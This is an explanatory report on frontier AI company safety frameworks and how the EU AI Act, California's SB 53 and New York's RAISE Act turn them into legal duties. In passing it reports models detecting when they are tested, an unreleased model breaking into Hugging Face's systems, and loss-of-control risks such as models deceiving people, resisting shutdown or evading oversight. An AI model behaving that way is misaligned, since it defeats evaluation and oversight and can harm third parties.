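# Company AI safety frameworks as a model for regulation in the European Union and the United States

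## What AI companies publish about safety, and which laws now apply

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, the companies that build them have published documents describing how they test models for severe dangers and what they will do if the results are alarming. The main dangers are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over the model. The companies began doing this voluntarily, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since made parts of the practice a legal requirement. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about whether this is a good way to make law.

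### The basic documents

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards follow. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own a Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI includes an area only if it can trace a plausible path to severe harm, can measure the relevant ability, and judges that the harm would be new and either immediate or irreparable. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

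A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. It covers one release, unlike the company's safety framework, which is standing policy. In its early 2025 card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, OpenAI reported that such models, before any safeguards, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, quotes the passage in its comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

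A capability level is a degree of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology when it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The finding about deep research therefore put it just short of High. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model at High, and during development for a model at Critical. The 2025 text also requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model further until it has specified adequate safeguards. Other companies use different names and scales.

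An escalation protocol sets out who is told, who decides and what must happen when a model nears a capability level or an incident occurs. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In a case from August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra, a model still in development, performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Before making a final determination, the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and committed to having government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's cyber abilities before release.

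### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, which was still called ARC Evals in 2023. It proposed that developers adopt a "responsible scaling policy", or RSP. "Scaling" is the industry's word for building ever more capable models. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an RSP states how dangerous a model the developer can handle with its current protections, and under what conditions it would have to stop building or releasing more capable models until those protections improved.

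METR gives the example of a model that could help someone make a bioweapon. The developer would need to be sure that no user could get such help from the model and that nobody could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let whoever has them run it. If the developer could not be sure about users, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not be sure about theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough. Besides such limits and protections, a good RSP would contain testing procedures, a plan for pausing, and a way for outsiders to check whether the company was keeping its word.

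METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought that fear premature, since development would stop only if tests found dangerous abilities. The scheme depends on the tests being good enough, and METR admitted that the science behind them was very new. METR also allowed a developer to continue development if it had exhausted other means of restraining reckless rivals, so long as it openly told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

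METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and it presented RSPs as a quick way to test methods that standards bodies, auditors and governments could later use. It did not think regulation should simply copy RSPs, because outsiders would likely want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. METR added some of this wording in October 2023, a month after the original post, because readers worried that the text might seem to offer RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

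Anthropic had by then published the first such policy, on 19 September 2023, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. The company said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling or delay the release of new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and credited ARC Evals with the inspiration. It called the commitments a best guess that would need rapid revision.

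The British government, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit that autumn, adopted the idea as "responsible capability scaling" and listed it first among the nine practices in its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. OpenAI (2023) published a first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described a set of "Critical Capability Levels", each defined as the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in a severe harm. The company would run "early warning" tests often enough to detect when a model was approaching one of these levels. They believed that the models of the day could not yet pose such risks.

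Four days later, on 21 May 2024, these separate efforts became something like an industry norm. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese firm Zhipu, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies signed later. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, say how it would keep below them, and explain what it would do if a model exceeded them. If no safeguard could bring the risk below its thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies choose their own thresholds, though with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

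The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with safety frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as before 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists twelve, out of the twenty companies that promised in Seoul to publish one. Six of the others had published no framework, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower or different. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had seven outside experts grade nine leading companies on evidence up to June 2026. Four of the nine still had no published framework. Of these four, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had signed in Seoul, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not.

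Existing frameworks differ a good deal in substance. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also scores twelve developers, with a median of about 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score only 54%. The assessors' main criticism is that the frameworks are vague, which often makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it has done what it promised.

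The frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some revisions loosen earlier promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. METR's 2023 exception had allowed this, but only as a last resort. These frequent changes make it harder to write laws based on the frameworks, since a statute that fixes today's practice may soon be out of date, while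 one that merely refers to a company's own framework relies on a text the company can rewrite.

### From voluntary practice to law

The laws have a good deal in common with the frameworks, and with each other. In CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank compares nine texts up to June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Four duties recur in all of them. The developer must have a safety framework, assess the risks of its models, reduce those risks, and publish the framework, if need be with sensitive parts removed. The main steps were these:

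- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for models above 10^26 FLOP of training (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation); President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- **June 2024:** The EU enacts the AI Act, which includes duties for providers of general-purpose AI models.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.
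- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its Code of Practice, a voluntary code by which model providers can show that they meet the AI Act.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers, in force since January 2026.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.
- **By June 2026:** Illinois approves SB 315, which adds a duty to use outside evaluators.
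- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. SB 53, which he later signed, was an attempt to carry out its recommendations. Analysts for the California State Assembly described the new bill as much narrower than the old one, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. According to CSIS, the same pattern holds across the states, with the most demanding bills failing and those closest to what companies already did becoming law. This is some evidence that company practice makes legislation easier to pass, but it does not show much about whether the resulting laws make anyone safer.

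Laws now influence company frameworks too. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework to explain how its practices line up with SB 53 and the EU's Code (OpenAI, 2026). The new document's risk tiers cover harmful manipulation and loss of control, which were not among the three areas the company tracked in its 2025 framework. CSIS notes that large-scale manipulation is one of the risks that European rules include and American bills leave out.

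The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI and for general-purpose models, including those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists examples of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides who gets a loan or assists in surgery. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and they bind the company that provides the model, whatever its customers do with it. The strictest of them apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines by their high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this category. An employer's program for sorting job applications will therefore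 not be subject to the high-risk rules before December 2027, but the company that provides the general-purpose model inside it already has obligations.

The United States has no comparable federal statute, and much of the debate is about whether to pass one and what it should contain.

### Four positions

Supporters of disclosure laws would require companies to publish their frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, but leave most of the content to the companies, as California and New York do. The European approach sets the duties in statute, then draws on industry practice through the Code of Practice to work out how companies can meet them. Advocates of binding standards and outside audits want public bodies to set the requirements and independent auditors to test compliance, because they object to companies choosing their own thresholds and checking their own results. Defenders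 of voluntary frameworks want companies to remain free to revise their methods as the technology changes, and want Congress to replace the state laws with a single, light federal rule.

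## The case for turning company frameworks into disclosure law

Disclosure laws would make companies publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report on each new model. The current case for such laws developed in California in the summer of 2025. Governor Newsom's working group reported in June, Anthropic published a proposal for such a law in July, and the state legislature was considering SB 53, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for the Senate floor, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the bill as a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

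### Why disclosure rather than fixed standards

Much of the case is that the science of testing AI models is still immature. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic expected that governments, companies and academics would need months or years to agree on safety standards and thorough testing methods. It thought rigid government standards would do harm in the meantime, because evaluation methods go out of date within months. A disclosure law avoids this problem by requiring a company to describe its tests without prescribing which ones to run. When better tests appear, the company can revise its framework without the legislature having to amend the statute.

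Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) judged the science in much the same way in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they wrote for Newsom's working group. They endorsed no particular bill. They called current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and noted evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so tests may understate the harm a model could do in real use. These weaknesses are a good reason not to write today's tests into a statute, but they also limit what disclosure can achieve, because a company can publish wrong results in good faith.

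Supporters also expect disclosure to produce evidence that legislators lack. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma": safety measures adopted early may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues propose starting with laws that generate evidence. A government that knows which safeguards developers already use can tell whether it needs to demand more, and can direct its limited enforcement staff to the companies that worry it most. Anthropic made the same argument to people who doubt that AI poses catastrophic risks, saying that published frameworks and system cards would help to show whether further regulation is warranted.

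Voluntary disclosure left large gaps. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards, and 15% for how people use the models and with what effects. These figures are old, and several companies have published their first safety frameworks since then.

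The report also draws on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI developers, like these companies, know more about the risks of their products than outsiders do, though they say explicitly that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

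The report draws two lessons from these cases, summed up as "trust but verify". The state should rely on companies' expertise and require them to publish what they know. It should also make sure that independent people can check the companies' claims, because the tobacco industry managed to distort public understanding even when good evidence was available. Independent checking is difficult now, partly because many AI companies' terms of service prohibit the research it would require. The report therefore recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models in the public interest.

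The final argument is that disclosure adds little expense, because developers already produce much of the information for their own use. Some of it is sensitive, but Bommasani and colleagues believe companies could reveal a good deal more without giving up security or trade secrets. Anthropic would also exempt smaller developers. Its example thresholds were around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Anthropic said the document required of companies above the threshold would resemble its own Responsible Scaling Policy and the frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

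Disclosure may also be easier to defend in court. A law that forces a company to publish something compels speech, which can conflict with the First Amendment. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold such a duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. A list of the tests a company has run seems to qualify. But disclosure laws also require companies to summarize their judgements of how likely their models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and those judgements are less clearly factual.

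Even if the leading companies already do most of this, the legislature argues that a law is needed because some developers report too little or too inconsistently. Anthropic's reason is that a company can withdraw a voluntary practice. In a later post on how it would comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law keeps companies from quietly abandoning their commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies. The argument is not wrong just because Anthropic has an interest in it, but a law modelled on Anthropic's own practice requires little change from it and puts the same duties on its rivals. A law that requires little beyond what the leading companies do now will mostly affect companies that do less, or that would otherwise have stopped.

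### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP or have started a training run they intend to take past that threshold. The FLOP count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

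The Act is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
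- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage. This definition of risk is one of the few points on which the legislature set its own standard. Its threshold for harm is far lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties. A company can keep its own definitions for internal purposes, but the framework it publishes under SB 53 must address the risks the Act defines.

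A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The remaining topics are internal governance, the use of outside assessors, and how the developer updates the framework and takes account of national standards, international standards and industry best practice.

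The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic. The Act does not specify where to set a threshold, which tests to run or which safeguards are good enough. Nor does it require the company to use outside assessors, so a company could state that it uses none. Here the legislature departed from the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, on which it otherwise relied heavily. The findings at the start of SB 53 repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word. The report named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but the corresponding sentence in SB 53 omits third-party evaluations.

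A frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and a large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card that contains this information is enough. The duty begins when the company makes the model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report. However, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

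SB 53 obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The words "comply with" turn a company's promises into legal obligations. Before the Act, a company that broke its own safety policy might have harmed its reputation without breaking any law aimed at frontier safety. Now the state can take it to court. The company may still change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new text with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

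**False statements and redactions.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable under the circumstances. Companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted text for five years.

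A frontier developer may not punish or silence an employee who reports information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it shows a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

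These rules close a gap that Bommasani and colleagues had identified. Most existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who revealed that a company had ignored its own safety policy might have had no protection. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large frontier developer to ignore its framework, so that employee would now be reporting a violation of law. Anthropic had similarly proposed making it illegal to lie about compliance, so that existing whistleblower laws would apply to people who exposed the lie. But SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

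A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its framework, or if it makes a forbidden statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have some of the same duties, but the Act sets no civil penalty for these smaller developers.

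### Two developers under the Californian thresholds

Suppose developer A has $2 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, while developer B has $200 million in revenue and a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP. A's model used three times the compute threshold for a frontier developer, and A's revenue is four times the $500 million threshold for a large one. A is therefore a large frontier developer and has every duty described above.

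Suppose company A commits in its framework to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release. If A releases a model without running the test, it has broken its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If A also writes in its system card that it ran the test, that false statement is a further violation. The law protects a member of A's risk team who reports this to the Attorney General. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.05% of A's annual revenue, so A would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

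Suppose company A finds the test too slow and removes its promise to run it before the release. A must publish the new framework and its reason for the change within 30 days, and may then release later models without the test. SB 53 does not specify which version binds A between the change and its publication.

B has none of these duties and need not publish even the basic report. Its model used only 40% of the Act's compute threshold, so B is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. If B continued to train the same model with another 7×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1×10^26 and B would become a frontier developer, though not a large one. B would then have to publish the basic facts about its next release, report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, but it would still not need a framework.

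The legislature exempted companies like B deliberately, because it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that these smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation might then be needed. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed a lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, combined with either $500 million in annual revenue from AI or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. Under that proposal, B would meet the compute threshold but remain exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development.

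### How New York's law differs

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law close to SB 53. Even the legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follow California's, often in the same words. The definitions of catastrophic risk and of a large frontier developer are the same, so the law would treat A and B as California does, provided that A's model operates at least partly in New York. The main differences are in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*:

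| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the company "handles" each topic |
| Models covered | No separate territorial limit | Only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt for academic research, if accredited and in New York |
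| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement of their identity, owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years |
| Cost of supervision | No charge to developers | Large developers share the cost |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
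| Whistleblowers | Special protections | No special protections |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's law has weaker internal checks on companies but stronger state oversight. The final text omits the whistleblower protections and third-party audits of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An employee at A who learns of a skipped test therefore gets no protection from the RAISE Act itself. But New York creates a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed its statement and paid its share of the costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, and must publish a list of the companies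 that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

The power to make rules may turn out to be the most important difference. California lets its Office of Emergency Services issue regulations only on which federal incident-reporting rules can take the place of the state's own. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. It could conceivably specify what a framework must contain in order to describe something "in detail". That would move New York some way from pure disclosure towards setting standards.

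### Can a company write a weak framework and comply with it?

Critics of disclosure laws point out that a company can comply by promising very little and keeping that promise. For example, a framework might commit a company to "consider appropriate safeguards" whenever it judges a model to be dangerous. The company could then release such a model with hardly any protection and still comply, as long as it had considered safeguards and honestly described what it did. A rival that had promised to have outside experts test its safeguards before release would violate the law if it skipped the test. SB 53 thus gives lawyers a reason to advise against precise promises. The danger is real, since vagueness was already the main complaint of the assessors in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

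SB 53 does prohibit a large developer from leaving out any of the ten topics, using a narrower definition of catastrophic risk, or publicly claiming to be more careful than it is. But these limits apply to a framework's coverage and honesty, and a poor framework can satisfy them.

Supporters mainly reply that publication exposes weak frameworks. Rivals can advertise their own stricter rules, journalists can ask why a company tests less than others do, and legislators can see where they need to step in. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top", in which companies adopt the best practices because everyone would notice if they did not. They want most disclosures to be public, rather than available only to a regulator, because journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify a technology's harms.

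Experience so far supports only part of this reply. Because the frameworks are public, outsiders read them, compare them and publish grades. But the vague frameworks that the assessors criticised were already public, so publication had not been enough to make them good. Publicity also did not stop four leading companies, including Anthropic, from weakening or dropping their pledges to pause. SB 53 now requires a large developer to justify such a change, which, as Anthropic wrote, prevents companies from abandoning commitments quietly. They can still abandon them openly, and "our competitors have not paused" would count as a justification.

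The reply also has a weakness, because Bommasani and colleagues' prediction of a race to the top assumes that third parties verify what companies disclose. Without such checks, outsiders can compare what companies have written but often cannot tell whether the companies have done it. The ban on false statements and the protection of whistleblowers help somewhat by making lying riskier, but they are much less useful against a company that sincerely believes in a bad test. SB 53 adopts the report's argument for publishing information but not the independent checks on which part of that argument depends.

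Bommasani and colleagues anticipated a related complaint, that disclosure can become "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and nothing improves. They recommend that the state have a concrete plan for analysing the information and basing decisions on it. California has part of such a plan. Starting in 2027, state bodies must report annually on critical safety incidents, on whistleblower reports and on whether the Act's definitions are still adequate. But no agency has the task of judging whether the frameworks are any good. New York comes closer, because from 2028 its new office must produce an annual report that recommends any changes to the law it considers necessary, and may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

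In June 2026, less than a year after its first proposal, Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI". It now wants the law to require independent evaluators and governments to have a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Supporters of disclosure can reasonably answer that this was always the plan, since Anthropic had called its 2025 proposal a first step that would help legislators decide whether to go further. But Anthropic's change of position counts against treating SB 53 as a finished template for other legislatures to copy.

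## The European approach: legal duties first, industry practice to fill them in

The European Union starts with legal duties, whereas California makes a company's own framework binding. The EU's AI Act requires every company that puts one of the most capable models on the EU market to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, whether or not the company has promised to do so. The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and the 40-page safety chapter of the Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. Much of the chapter resembles what companies had already written in their own frameworks.

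### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (quoted from artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition). The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's wide reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from one model to the many products that other companies build on it.

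SB 53 sets its threshold in deaths, injuries and dollars, while the European definition contains no figures and covers more kinds of harm. If a model led to discrimination against millions of people, this could be a systemic risk in Europe because of its effect on fundamental rights, but it would not be a catastrophic risk in California. The European definition also compares each model's capabilities with those of the best models at the time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 may be far behind it in 2026.

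A regulator would struggle to apply such definitions directly, so the Act adds a presumption based on training compute. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its rules, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. The recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also states that people may understand a model's full range of abilities only after its release. A company can estimate training compute before training starts, so the presumption can apply before anyone can test the model. The Commission can change the threshold by secondary legislation when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes that necessary.

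The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. In the notification, the company may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company must substantiate this argument, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the category. If the company fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model.

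The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It applies criteria in an annex to the Act, and can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category while protecting trade secrets.

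Developers A and B, the two invented companies from the discussion of SB 53, show how much wider the European net is:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Training compute | 3×10^26 FLOP | 4×10^25 FLOP |
| Compute relative to the EU threshold | 30 times | 4 times |
| Status in California | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| Status in the EU, if the model is on the market there | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed |

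In Europe B has the same basic duties as A, and its lower revenue doesn't affect whether the Act applies. B could try to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that most of its compute went into generating video and that the model is poor at biology and programming. Merely being smaller than A would not be enough. If B had used 8×10^24 FLOP, the model would have fallen below the threshold, but the Commission could still have designated it.

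### The four duties and the fines behind them

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk:

- **Evaluation:** test the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation:** assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the development, release or use of the model.
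- **Incident reporting:** record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- **Cybersecurity:** adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

These come on top of the duties of every general-purpose model provider, which are to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

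The duties begin long before release. The Commission adopted guidelines on their scope on 18 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes a passage in which the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and longest phase of training. Later work by the same provider is part of that lifecycle, and the provider must assess the risks throughout. California's public reporting duty, by contrast, begins only when a company makes a model available to others.

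The Act gave companies time to adapt. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not enforce the duties in their first year, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission says it still prefers to start with technical talks with a company. If those fail, it can demand information and access to the model, require safeguards, impose fines, or have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

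The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies when a company breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. For A, the limit would be $60 million, sixty times the Californian maximum for a single violation. For B, 3% of revenue would be $6 million, so the limit would be €15 million. The fine could therefore take a larger share of B's revenue than of A's. Recall may be the more serious threat to both, since a company barred from the European market loses income for as long as the ban lasts.

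### Who wrote the Code

Article 55 requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify which risks to look for, how to measure them or how much risk is too much. The Code is meant to provide this guidance until European standards bodies produce formal standards.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that model providers, companies that build on their models, academics and civil society groups also took part. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

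The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is divided into ten commitments. Its lead drafters were Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report.

### The ten commitments

**Commitment 1** is to have a Safety and Security Framework. The idea comes from the companies, as does most of the outline: how a company tests its models, which risk levels it distinguishes, and which safeguards it needs at each. Samwald and colleagues added several elements that were not in METR's original 2023 proposal. A signatory must estimate when one of its models will reach the next risk level, and justify the estimate. It must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead. It must also review the framework at least every 12 months and record each time it failed to follow it,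 and why.

If B notifies the Commission of its model on 1 March, it must approve its framework by 29 March or two weeks before the release, whichever comes first. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text.

**Commitment 2** is to identify systemic risks, and it is where the Code departs most clearly from company practice. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first two were standard in company frameworks. Loss of control overlaps with OpenAI's concern about AI that speeds up AI research, but it also covers a model that deceives people or resists being shut down. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

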